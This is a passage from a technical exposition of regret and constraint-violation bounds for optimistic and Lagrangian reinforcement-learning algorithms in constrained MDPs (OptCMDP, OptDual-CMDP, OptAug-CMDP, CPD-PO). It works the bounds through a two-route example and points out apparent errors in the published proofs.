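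Truncation does not fit the linear program, because a truncated value is no longer linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose that the only action at the first step has an estimated cost of −0.5 after its bonus, and leads to a state with one action of cost 1 and another of cost 0.2. The two possible plans have total costs of 0.5 and −0.3, and a plan that chooses the second action by a fair coin toss has a total of 0.1. Truncating these totals at zero changes −0.3 to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. The occupancy measure of the coin-tossing plan is the average of the other two, so any weighted sum of occupancies that gave those plans 0.5 and 0 would give the coin-tossing plan 0.25 instead of 0.1.

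Truncating the cost of each action before planning does not help either, although it would keep the program linear. In the two-route example, the cost arises in the hazard state, one step after the choice of route, so the cost of the choice itself is $0-4\beta$. Raising that to zero would remove the entire bonus. If the estimate of $p$ were then slightly too high, the planner would wrongly reject the optimal policy.

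Backward induction would handle truncation easily but can't enforce the limit. Efroni and colleagues left open whether any polynomial-time method can do both. If one exists, they expect it to match the performance of OptCMDP up to constant and logarithmic factors. The same difficulty arises in problems with too many states to list, where the agent estimates values from features of the states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), which uses clipped value functions in that setting, calls computing the policy a non-trivial challenge.

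An algorithm can avoid solving the constrained program directly by subtracting the cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward. Each planning step is then an unconstrained problem, which backward induction can again solve. Liu and colleagues take this approach for a statistical reason. The sharpest analyses of unconstrained learning rely on the values from step $h+1$ onwards not depending on the estimation errors at step $h$. This holds under backward induction but fails for the constrained program, because enforcing the limit over the whole episode makes the policy depend on the estimated transitions at every step. The regret bound that one can prove is therefore larger. Liu and colleagues also update the model only when the number of visits to some pair has doubled.

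## Why optimism keeps regret and violation sublinear

Before each episode, OptCMDP computes a planned reward and a planned cost for the policy it will play. The actual reward may be lower than planned, and the actual cost higher. Efroni and colleagues prove that both errors depend on how uncertain the agent still is about the states and actions the policy visits, and that the total error over $K$ episodes grows only in proportion to $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors.

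### When the intervals hold

The proof needs three conditions to hold throughout the $K$ episodes, and each fails with probability at most $\delta/3$. The intervals for rewards and costs must contain the true means, and the intervals for transition probabilities must contain the true probabilities. The agent must also visit each state-action pair about as often as its policies make likely:

$$n_h(s,a) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\sum_{j<k} q_h^{\pi_j}(s,a) \;-\; H\ln\frac{3SAH}{\delta}.$$

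The sum is the expected number of visits under the policies played before episode $k$. This condition rules out long runs of bad luck in which the agent keeps choosing policies that should reach a pair but rarely reaches it, and so collects little data there. All three conditions hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the rest of the argument assumes them.

### One gap bounds both quantities

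Write $\tilde V_r^k$ and $\tilde V_c^k$ for the planned reward and planned cost of $\pi_k$, the policy the agent plays in episode $k$. Optimism gives $\tilde V_r^k \ge V_r^{\pi^{*}}$, and the planner enforces the limit, so $\tilde V_c^k \le \tau$. Therefore

$$V_r^{\pi^{*}} - V_r^{\pi_k} \;\le\; \tilde V_r^k - V_r^{\pi_k}, \qquad V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau \;\le\; V_c^{\pi_k} - \tilde V_c^k .$$

The left-hand sides are the regret and the excess cost of the episode. The right-hand sides compare the planned performance of $\pi_k$ with its actual performance, so they don't involve the unknown optimal policy. Taking absolute values on the right also bounds the positive parts of the regret and excess cost, so the bounds hold even when good episodes aren't allowed to offset bad ones. With several constraints, the same step works for each cost separately, and the number of constraints enters only through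 the logarithm in the radii.

The published proof contains a small slip here. Efroni and colleagues say that the planned cost of $\pi_k$ is never above its true cost, but optimism only guarantees that some plausible model has this property, and the planner may pick a different one. Suppose the limit in the two-route example were 0.5 and the agent's interval for $p$ were 0.1 to 0.3. Always going fast would satisfy the limit under every plausible $p$, so the planner could choose $p=0.3$, which would overstate the true cost of 0.2. The slip is harmless because the lemma they apply next bounds the absolute difference between the two costs.

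### From the gap to the confidence radii

The value difference lemma splits the gap into contributions from single steps. OptCMDP-bonus needed a version of it that averages over the estimated process. Here the useful version averages over the true one:

$$\tilde V_r^k - V_r^{\pi_k} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k,P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big((\tilde r_h - r_h)(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{s'}(\tilde P_h - P_h)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,\tilde V_{r,h+1}^k(s')\Big)\Big],$$

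where $\tilde V_{r,h+1}^k(s')$ is the planned reward from state $s'$ at step $h+1$ onwards. To see why it holds, consider a process that follows the true model for the first $h$ steps and the planned model afterwards. Increasing $h$ by one changes the reward and the transition probabilities at a single step. Adding up the $H$ changes leads from the planned model to the true one.

The average over the true process matters because it covers the states and actions the agent actually visits. The plan may be badly wrong about a remote part of the process, but this affects the gap only to the extent that $\pi_k$ visits that part, and those visits give the agent data about it.

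Each term in the sum is small when the radii are small. The optimistic reward $\tilde r_h$ is at most $2\beta_h$ above the true mean, since the estimate may be up to $\beta_h$ too high and the planner adds another $\beta_h$. Similarly, the planned and true transition probabilities differ by at most $2\beta_h^P$ for each next state. The planned values are at most of order $H$, so the transition error contributes at most about $H\sum_{s'}\beta^P_h(s_h,a_h,s')$.

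Let $\mathcal N$ be the largest number of next states that any one state-action pair can lead to. The Bernstein radii contain the square roots of the estimated probabilities, and the square roots of $\mathcal N$ probabilities that sum to 1 add up to at most $\sqrt{\mathcal N}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this leaves

$$\big|\tilde V_r^k - V_r^{\pi_k}\big| \;\lesssim\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k,P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(H\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal N}{n_h(s_h,a_h)}} + \frac{HS}{n_h(s_h,a_h)}\Big)\Big],$$

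with any count of zero replaced by 1. The same bound holds for cost.

In the two-route example, only the hazard probability is uncertain. Suppose that the agent goes fast with probability $x$ and plans with $\tilde p = 0.2-\beta$. The sum for the cost then has one non-zero term, of size $x\beta$, because a hazard costs 1. At $\beta=0.05$ the agent goes fast two thirds of the time, so the plan underestimates the cost by 0.033, which is the amount by which the true cost of 0.133 exceeds the limit. The agent knows the fast route's reward, so the planned reward is correct, the whole error is in the cost, and the positive regret is zero.

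### Adding up the radii

It remains to add the terms over all episodes. Take one state-action pair at one step. The agent's first visit contributes 1, because the count is still zero, and the next $n$ visits contribute $1/\sqrt1,\ 1/\sqrt2,\ \dots,\ 1/\sqrt n$. Since $1/\sqrt x$ decreases, each term is at most the area under the curve over the preceding unit interval:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt i} \;\le\; \int_{i-1}^{i}\frac{dx}{\sqrt x} \;=\; 2\big(\sqrt i-\sqrt{i-1}\big).$$

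Summing from 1 to $n$, everything on the right cancels except the last root:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{\sqrt i} \;\le\; 2\sqrt n .$$

For $n=100$ the sum is 18.6 and the bound is 20. For $n=10{,}000$ the sum is 198.5 and the bound is 200, so a hundred times as many visits produce only about ten times as much error.

The two-route agent shows the same growth. Once $\beta$ is below 0.1, its expected excess in an episode is $x\beta$, where $x$ is the chance that the agent makes a fast trip and adds to its data. The total excess is therefore roughly the sum of $\beta$ over the fast trips, except that each of the first 185 or so fast trips adds 0.1. The table assumes, as before, that the agent's estimate stays at 0.2 and that it uses a single Hoeffding interval with a 5 per cent chance of error. OptCMDP's intervals are wider, so its totals would be larger.

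| Episodes | Fast trips (about) | Total excess over the limit | Average excess per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 789 | 58 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 5,956 | 191 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 53,035 | 607 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000,000 | 509,600 | 1,920 | 0.0019 |

In a general problem the agent divides its visits among many pairs. At each step $h$ it makes $K$ visits in total, one per episode. The sum of $2\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}$ over the $SA$ pairs is largest when the visits are evenly spread, and is then $2\sqrt{SAK}$. Over $H$ steps this becomes $2H\sqrt{SAK}$. Multiplying by the factor $H\sqrt{\mathcal N}$ from the previous bound gives a total of order

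$$H^2\sqrt{SA\,\mathcal N K}.$$

The $1/n$ terms matter much less. Their sum over $n$ visits is at most $1+\ln n$, or about 10 for 10,000 visits, so they add only a constant and logarithmic terms.

The gap is an average over the visits that $\pi_k$ is likely to make, while the counts cover the visits the agent has already made. The condition on visit counts connects the two. It is useless for a pair until the expected number of visits exceeds a few times $H\ln(3SAH/\delta)$, and the visits before then add another term that does not grow with $K$.

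### The two theorems

For OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues state that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+(K)\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{Viol}_+(K)\;\le\;\tilde O\Big(H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal N K}+SAH^2(\sqrt{\mathcal N}+H)\Big),$$

where $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms. The bound also covers the totals after any smaller number of episodes. For OptCMDP-bonus they give

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+(K)\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{Viol}_+(K)\;\le\;\tilde O\Big(H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal N K}+\mathcal N S^2AH^5+S^3AH^4\Big).$$

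The leading terms are the same, which is a little surprising given how far the estimates of OptCMDP-bonus can stray outside the possible range. Multiplying the transition errors by those estimates would have made the leading term larger. Efroni and colleagues avoid this by writing the planned value as the true value plus a difference. The true value lies between 0 and $H$, so that part behaves as before. The remaining part is a transition error multiplied by an error in value, and both shrink as data accumulates. Its sum is at most a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt X$, where $X$ is the total gap they are trying to bound. They end up with an inequality of the form

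$$X\le a+b\sqrt X .$$

Since $b\sqrt X\le \tfrac12X+\tfrac12b^2$, it follows that $X\le 2a+b^2$. The term $b^2$ is of order $\mathcal N S^2AH^5$, so the overshoot adds a large amount that does not grow with $K$.

If every next state is possible, so that $\mathcal N=S$, the constant term for OptCMDP-bonus is of order $S^3AH^5$. The published term for OptCMDP is $SAH^2(\sqrt S+H)$, but it seems to be missing a factor of $S$ in one place. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is of order $SAH^2$, and multiplying it by $HS$ gives $S^2AH^3$, where the proof has $SAH^3$. Even after this correction, the constant term for OptCMDP-bonus is larger by a factor of about $SH^2$.

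With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that factor is about 40,000. No policy can lose more than $H$ per episode, so a bound is informative only once it falls below $HK$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for OptCMDP does so after roughly 100 million episodes, and the bound for OptCMDP-bonus after about 1.7 trillion. The algorithms may do far better than these worst-case figures, but the theorems are mainly informative about how fast regret and violation grow.

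### The size of the leading term

The derivation above gave $H^2\sqrt{SA\,\mathcal N K}$, whereas the theorems have $H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal N K}$, without the $A$. Because of this discrepancy, later papers quote the result differently. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) take $\mathcal N$ to count the possible transitions of all state-action pairs together, replace it by $S^2A$, and report $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$. Bura and colleagues report $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

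The definition of $\mathcal N$ is ambiguous, but the proof uses it for the number of next states reachable from a single state-action pair, which is at most $S$. The proof's bound on the visits contains $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$. The product is at most $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, so the bound that Bura and colleagues give is the right size. Under this reading, the bound must also include $A$. A CMDP whose limit excludes no policy is an ordinary Markov decision process, for which no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. Without the $A$, the upper bound would be smaller than that whenever $A$ exceeds $SH$.

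Liu, Li and Yang reach the same $\sqrt{S^2AH^4K}$ bound with this style of argument, a factor of $\sqrt{SH}$ above the lower bound. They trace the loss to the step that multiplies the summed transition errors by $H$, as if every error pushed the value in the worst direction. One sharper proof for unconstrained problems requires that, at every state and step, the planned value is at least the optimal value and the optimal value is at least the value of the policy played. A constraint breaks the second inequality. In Haviv's example, the optimal policy takes the \$10 action at $y$ because of what may happen elsewhere, but a policy that takes the \$20 action earns more from $y$ onwards.

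For problems that tolerate small violations, Liu, Li and Yang have since reduced the leading term to $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ by planning with a Lagrange multiplier. But they bound signed regret and signed violation, so their result doesn't replace the older guarantee for the positive parts.

### Why the agent still breaks the limit

The planner's set of allowed policies includes every safe policy, but usually also some unsafe ones near the edge of the safe set. The planner picks the policy with the highest planned reward from this larger set. When the constraint lowers the achievable reward, as it normally does, the policies with the highest planned reward are just outside the safe set.

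An agent can have sublinear violation without ever playing a safe policy. In the two-route example, which is a rather extreme case, the agent goes fast more than half the time as long as the lower end of the interval for $p$ is below the true value of 0.2. With high probability, it therefore exceeds the limit in every episode.

The proof cannot give a stronger guarantee than this, because it bounds the excess by a radius that is positive after any finite number of visits. An optimistic search has the same defect in the setting of *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, where an adversary chooses the losses. That paper's algorithm checks the chosen policy using high estimates of its cost and, if necessary, mixes it with a policy already known to be safe.

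### Why the proof needs no safety margin

The argument does not assume that a safe policy is known or that any policy has a cost strictly below the limit. It holds even if the cost of $\pi^{*}$ equals the limit and no other policy has a lower cost.

If the limit in the two-route example is $\tau=0$, only "always slow" is safe, and its Slater gap is zero. The agent goes fast as long as its interval for $p$ includes 0, which lasts about 46 trips if its estimate stays at 0.2. After that, any use of the fast route has a positive planned cost, so the agent always takes the slow route. Its total violation is about 9, however many episodes follow.

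A method that tightened the limit for safety would find no acceptable policy here. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers also have trouble, because their proofs use the Slater gap to bound the multiplier's size. Efroni and colleagues assume a strictly safe policy only for their two Lagrangian algorithms. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) bounds the positive regret of a Lagrangian method at order $\sqrt K$, but the Slater gap is in the denominator, so the bound goes to infinity as the gap goes to zero.

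## Lagrange multipliers and the cancellation of errors

OptCMDP solves a linear program with up to $S^2AH$ variables before every episode. A Lagrangian method can avoid this by subtracting a multiplier times the cost from the reward and planning without the constraint. It then raises the multiplier if the planned cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. Efroni and colleagues analysed two such algorithms in 2020, but could only prove bounds that let episodes with costs below the limit cancel violations in others. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better, and three papers between 2023 and 2025 showed that it can.

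### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian of a CMDP is

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi}-\tau\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of expected cost above the limit and the bonus for each unit below it. Each constraint has its own multiplier.

Let $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)$ be the best result at price $\lambda$. It is never less than $V_r^{\pi^{*}}$, because $\pi^{*}$ is within the limit and so has nothing to pay. Strong duality means that at the right price the two are equal:

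$$\min_{\lambda\ge0} D(\lambda) = V_r^{\pi^{*}}.$$

This follows from linear programming duality, since reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. If we plot each policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis, the points fill a convex region whose upper edge gives the highest reward for each level of cost. The optimal multiplier $\lambda^{*}$ is the slope of that edge at the cost limit $\tau$, or the rate at which the highest reward increases as the limit is loosened.

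In the two-route example, an agent that goes fast with probability $x$ has

$$\mathcal L = x-\lambda(0.2x-0.1) = (1-0.2\lambda)\,x+0.1\lambda .$$

When $\lambda<5$, always going fast is best, and $D(\lambda)=1-0.1\lambda$. When $\lambda>5$, never going fast is best, and $D(\lambda)=0.1\lambda$. $D$ is smallest at $\lambda^{*}=5$, where it equals 0.5, the reward of the half-and-half policy. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would let the agent go fast 55 per cent of the time and earn 0.05 more, which is five times the change in the limit.

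A strictly safe policy puts a ceiling on the right price. If $\bar\pi$ has Slater gap $\zeta$, its Lagrangian at $\lambda^{*}$ is at least $V_r^{\bar\pi}+\lambda^{*}\zeta$, and this cannot exceed $V_r^{\pi^{*}}$. Therefore

$$\lambda^{*} \le \frac{V_r^{\pi^{*}}-V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\zeta} \le \frac{H}{\zeta}.$$

The middle expression is the quantity that Efroni and colleagues call $\rho$. In the example, $\rho$ and $\lambda^{*}$ are both 5.

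### Planning at the current price

OptDual-CMDP starts with a price of zero. In episode $k$ it uses the same confidence set and the same optimistic rewards and costs as OptCMDP, and solves

$$\max_{\pi,\,P'}\; V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}(P')-\lambda_k V_{\tilde c}^{\pi}(P') .$$

It plays the resulting policy $\pi_k$ and updates the price according to the planned cost $\tilde V_c^k$:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(\tilde V_c^k-\tau)\big]_+,\qquad \eta=\frac{\rho}{H\sqrt K}\ \text{ for one constraint.}$$

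Backward induction works again because each step now maximises a single number, the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. In Haviv's example, the agent in state $y$ only has to compare the extra \$10 a step that action $b$ earns with the multiplier times the extra time spent in bad states, regardless of what happens in the other region.

The planner still chooses a favourable transition model, but it can do so separately for each state-action pair by shifting as much probability as the intervals allow towards the best next states. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, this takes a few million elementary operations plus some sorting, whereas the extended linear program for the same problem has two million variables.

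OptDual-CMDP needs a strictly safe policy to exist, which OptCMDP did not. The agent does not have to know this policy, but it needs $\rho$ to set the step size. For one constraint, and leaving out terms that do not grow with $K$, Efroni and colleagues prove

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\tilde O\big(H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal N K}+\rho H\sqrt K\big),\qquad \mathrm{Viol}(K)\le\tilde O\Big(\big(1+\tfrac1\rho\big)H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal N K}\Big).$$

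The leading terms appear to be missing a factor of $\sqrt A$, as in the bounds for OptCMDP. The $1/\rho$ is also odd, since it makes the violation bound worse when the constraint reduces the agent's reward only slightly. It comes from dividing by $\rho$ in the proof, and using the larger of $\rho$ and 1 would remove it. Liu, Li and Yang have since improved these leading terms, also for the signed measures.

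### Why cautious and risky episodes cancel

The price works like a running account of the violation. Every update raises it by at least $\eta$ times the planned excess, where a shortfall counts as a negative excess. Adding up all the updates gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\tilde V_c^k-\tau\big)\le\frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

If the model is known, the optimal policy for any multiplier above $\lambda^{*}$ satisfies the constraint, so the multiplier stops rising soon after it passes $\lambda^{*}$. The signed violation is then at most about $\rho/\eta=H\sqrt K$. When the agent must learn the model, the bound must also account for the difference between planned and true costs.

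A similar argument bounds the regret. Since $\pi_k$ maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda_k$, its reward falls short of $V_r^{\pi^{*}}$ by at most $\lambda_k$ times its slack (the limit minus its cost). With a known model, these products sum to at most $\eta H^2K/2$, which is of order $\rho H\sqrt K$. Both arguments bound only a signed sum, in which an episode below the limit counts negatively.

Individual episodes can be bad because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, and backward induction returns one. In the two-route example, it returns "always fast" when the multiplier is below 5 and "always slow" when it is above 5. At exactly 5, every policy is equally good, including the half-and-half policy, but backward induction still returns a deterministic one. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty.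 When several policies are optimal at the same multiplier, $D$ can have a kink there, so its gradient does not shrink to zero as the multiplier approaches the minimizer. In the example, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 0.1 at 5.

Suppose that an agent knows that $p=0.2$ and follows OptDual-CMDP's rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier. With $K=10{,}000$, the step size is 0.025, so each fast episode raises the multiplier by 0.0025. The agent goes fast for the first 2,000 episodes, until the multiplier reaches 5, and then alternates between fast and slow.

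| Episodes | Signed violation | Positive violation | Signed regret | Positive regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 600 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 630 | 5,300 | −3,200 | 23,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 51,000 | −10,000 | 245,000 |

The signed violation grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, as the theorem guarantees, but the positive violation and positive regret grow in proportion to $K$. Over a million episodes, the agent exceeds the limit 51 per cent of the time. The agent with OptCMDP's planner had a total positive violation of only about 1,920, although it had to learn $p$.

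The signed bounds still hold for the mixture that picks one of the $K$ policies at random, but Lu and colleagues object that using it requires storing every policy, and that the policy picked may violate the constraints badly.

### Smaller policy steps

OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes the policy gradually instead of replacing it in every episode. It evaluates the current policy with the estimated transition probabilities and the exploration bonuses of OptCMDP-bonus. This gives $Q_{r,h}^k(s,a)$ and $Q_{c,h}^k(s,a)$, the estimated reward and cost from step $h$ onwards after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then makes a mirror descent step, which multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that depends on how good the action looks at the current price:

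$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\alpha\,\big[Q_{r,h}^k(s,a)-\lambda_kQ_{c,h}^k(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The price follows the same rule as before, except that it cannot exceed a cap. The step size $\alpha$ is of order $1/\big(H(1+\rho)\sqrt K\big)$.

The agent now needs only one policy evaluation for the reward and one for each cost. It can also use the truncation that OptCMDP-bonus could not. The algorithm computes the values of a fixed policy backwards from the last step, so it can raise any negative cost estimate to zero as it goes.

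The bounds are slightly worse than those for OptDual-CMDP, and they still apply to signed quantities. For one constraint, the $\rho H\sqrt K$ term in the regret bound becomes $(1+\rho)H^2\sqrt K$, and the violation bound gains a term of order $H^2\sqrt K$.

Without a cap, the multiplier could grow without limit, and so could the estimated values that enter the policy update. But a cap that is too low leaves the agent with too little reason to avoid cost. Efroni and colleagues set the cap at $\rho$, which is too low in the two-route example, where $\rho$ is exactly the optimal multiplier. At any multiplier up to 5, the fast route is at least as attractive as the slow one, so the agent never has a reason to use it less. An agent that knows $p$, starts by choosing each route with equal probability and uses the published step sizes ends up taking the fast route about 90 per cent of the time,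 and even its signed violation grows in proportion to $K$. Efroni and colleagues remark that a higher cap would also work, but in this example a higher cap is necessary.

With a cap of $2\rho=10$ and the same step sizes, the agent no longer gets stuck, but it swings between going fast about 90 per cent of the time and about 10 per cent of the time. Each full cycle lasts roughly $140\sqrt K$ episodes. The average cost over a cycle equals the limit, but in a run of a million episodes the agent stays above the limit for about 70,000 episodes in a row.

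Müller and colleagues observed such swings in simulations of both algorithms. They generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, and made the reward and constraint conflict, because otherwise a policy can satisfy the constraint easily and no swings occur. Both algorithms kept violating the limit throughout the simulation. Larger step sizes made the swings faster but not smaller. Both algorithms also did better on the signed measures than the alternatives that Müller and colleagues proposed, so a comparison based only on signed regret would have favoured the algorithms that kept breaking the limit. The experiment used one small environment and the best of six parameter settings for each algorithm, but its results agree with the theory.

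Efroni and colleagues attributed the weaker bounds to the underlying optimisation methods, not to their proof. A positive bound therefore required changing the algorithm.

### A penalty that grows with the excess

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer with an algorithm called OptAug-CMDP. It uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which replaces the fixed price by a quadratic penalty. For one constraint, each learning episode solves

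$$\max_{\pi,\,P'}\; V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}(P')-\frac{1}{2\eta_k}\Big[\lambda_k+\eta_k\big(V_{\tilde c}^{\pi}(P')-\tau\big)\Big]_+^2 .$$

The multiplier update has the same form as in OptDual-CMDP, with step size $\eta_k$. Within a plan, the penalty for an additional unit of cost is now $\lambda_k+\eta_k(V_{\tilde c}^{\pi}(P')-\tau)$, or zero if this is negative. Because this penalty increases with the plan's cost, a randomised policy can be strictly better than either deterministic one.

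In the two-route example with $p$ known, take $\lambda_1=0$ and $\eta_1=100$. The agent increases $x$ until the marginal penalty on cost reaches 5, which happens at $x=0.75$. The cost then exceeds its limit by 0.05, so the update sets the multiplier to $100\times0.05=5$. In the next episode the unique best choice is $x=0.5$, and the agent stays there.

The planned excess in each episode is at most $(\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k)/\eta_k$ and the step sizes increase, so the proof can bound each episode separately. OptDual-CMDP uses steps of order $1/\sqrt K$, but the steps $\eta_k$ in OptAug-CMDP grow like $k^{2.5}$, where $k$ now counts the learning episodes. The multipliers grow at most linearly in $k$, so the planned excess is of order $k/k^{2.5}=k^{-1.5}$, and its sum stays bounded. The planned loss of reward is of order $k^2/k^{2.5}=k^{-0.5}$, which sums to order $\sqrt K$. The estimation errors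 add another $\sqrt K$ term to both totals.

To keep the multipliers under control, the agent must know a strictly safe policy $\bar\pi$ and its gap $\zeta$, or a lower bound on the gap. It starts by playing $\bar\pi$ for a number of episodes of order

$$K'=\tilde O\Big(\max\Big\{\frac{S^2AH^3}{\zeta},\ \frac{\mathcal N SAH^4}{\zeta^2}\Big\}\Big).$$

After this pre-training, $\bar\pi$ still has a comfortable margin in every model the planner may choose later. The agent never breaks the limit during pre-training, but it gives up reward. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a gap of 1, the formula gives about 16 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

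The result is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+(K)\le\tilde O\big(\sqrt{\mathcal N SAH^4K}+S^2AH^3+K'H\big),\qquad \mathrm{Viol}_+(K)\le\tilde O\big(\sqrt{\mathcal N SAH^4K}+S^2AH^3\big).$$

Its leading term contains the $A$ missing from the 2020 bounds, and its constant term has the extra factor of $S$ that the published OptCMDP bound seems to lack.

The drawback of OptAug-CMDP is the amount of computation it needs. The quadratic penalty rules out using backward induction directly, so Müller and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method. It replaces the curved objective with a linear approximation, solves the resulting unconstrained problem by backward induction, moves part of the way towards the solution and repeats. Episode $k$ may require solving on the order of $\eta_kS^2AH/\epsilon_k$ such problems, where $\epsilon_k$ is the permitted error. The theorem lets $\epsilon_k$ shrink like $1/\eta_k$, so the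 number grows like $k^5$, which is polynomial but hardly practical. OptCMDP already had a bound of the same order for the positive measures, with one linear program per episode and without needing a safe policy. OptAug-CMDP is interesting mainly because it showed that a Lagrangian method can avoid cancellation.

### Damping the swings

The 2024 algorithm of Müller and colleagues keeps the cheap updates of OptPrimalDual-CMDP and adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

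$$\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^{\pi}-\lambda\big(V_c^{\pi}-\tau\big)+\mu\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big),\qquad \mathcal H(\pi)=-\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\log\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\Big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is larger when the policy is more random, and $\mu$ is a small positive weight. At any given price there is now a single best policy, which changes smoothly as the price changes. The quadratic term pulls the price towards zero:

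$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\Big\{\lambda_{\max},\ \big[(1-\eta\mu)\lambda_k+\eta(\tilde V_c^k-\tau)\big]_+\Big\}.$$

The policy update gains a bonus of $-\mu\log\pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)$, which favours actions the policy rarely uses. The algorithm also needs an optimistic estimate of the entropy, because the total entropy depends on which states the agent reaches.

With a known model and small enough steps, each update shrinks the distance to the solution of the regularised problem by a constant factor, down to a small remainder, so the swings die out. But the regularised solution slightly violates the constraint. Regularisation pulls the multiplier $\lambda$ towards zero, and holding it in place requires the expected cost to stay above its limit by $\mu\lambda$. This excess is about $5\mu$ in the two-route example. At $\mu=0.001$, the agent ends up going fast 52.5 per cent of the time, with an expected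 cost of 0.105.

The agent has to make $\mu$ small to reduce this error, but a small $\mu$ damps the swings slowly. Müller and colleagues choose $\mu=K^{-1/7}$, a step size of order $K^{-5/7}$ and a cap of $\lambda_{\max}=(H/\zeta)K^{1/14}$. The error per episode is then of order $K^{-1/14}$, so both positive regret and positive violation are at most of order

$$K^{13/14}\approx K^{0.93},$$

with a factor polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\zeta$.

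This was the first sublinear bound on the positive measures for a primal-dual algorithm with practical updates, and the algorithm needs about as much computation per episode as OptPrimalDual-CMDP. The bound requires a strictly safe policy to exist. The agent need not know such a policy, but the step size and the cap depend on $\zeta$.

The rate is so slow that halving the bound on the average violation takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a bound of order $\sqrt K$. In the two-route example, the permanent excess $5\mu$ falls to 0.01 only when $K$ is about $8\times10^{18}$. Müller and colleagues say they chose the parameters for their simulations by experiment, because the theoretical values would show a benefit only after many episodes. The simulations therefore support the use of damping but don't test the theorem's parameters.

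### A price of zero or a very high one

Francesco Emanuele Stradi and three colleagues closed the gap in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, does not search for the right price. After each episode it estimates the cost of the current policy optimistically. If the estimate is within the limit, the price is zero, and otherwise it is

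$$\lambda_k=\frac{H+1}{\zeta}.$$

With a price of zero, an unusually cautious policy earns no refund, so it cannot make up for a risky one. Leaving estimation errors aside, the agent is maximising

$$f(\pi)=V_r^{\pi}-\frac{H+1}{\zeta}\big[V_c^{\pi}-\tau\big]_+ .$$

The right price is at most $H/\zeta$, so the high price always exceeds it by at least $1/\zeta$. By duality, every policy then satisfies

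$$V_r^{\pi^{*}}-f(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1\zeta\big[V_c^{\pi}-\tau\big]_+ .$$

The left-hand side is nonnegative and at least as large as the loss of reward, $V_r^{\pi^{*}}-V_r^{\pi}$. A bound on its sum over the episodes therefore bounds positive regret and positive violation together.

In the two-route example the high multiplier is $3/0.1=30$. An agent that always goes fast gets $1-30\times0.1=-2$, and one that always goes slow gets 0. Alternating between them averages −1, while the half-and-half policy gets 0.5.

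A Lagrange multiplier that jumps between 0 and 30 would disrupt many learning methods. CPD-PO therefore updates its policy with an algorithm by Haipeng Luo, Chen-Yu Wei and Chung-Wei Lee, designed for problems where an adversary may change the losses from one episode to the next. This algorithm improves the action probabilities state by state, without a linear program. Estimating the cost of the current policy takes one pass of dynamic programming.

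For one constraint, and in a process where the agent may be in any of the $S$ states at each step, the leading terms are

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+(K)\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^4S\sqrt{AK}}{\zeta}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Viol}_+(K)\le\tilde O\big(H^4S\sqrt{AK}\big).$$

The violation bound does not contain $\zeta$, because the $1/\zeta$ in the size of the penalties cancels the $1/\zeta$ in the inequality above. The agent must know $\zeta$ to set the penalties, but it does not need to know a safe policy. Both bounds grow with $K at the same rate as OptCMDP's, but the violation bound is larger by a factor of about $H^2$ and the regret bound by a factor of about $H^2/\zeta$.

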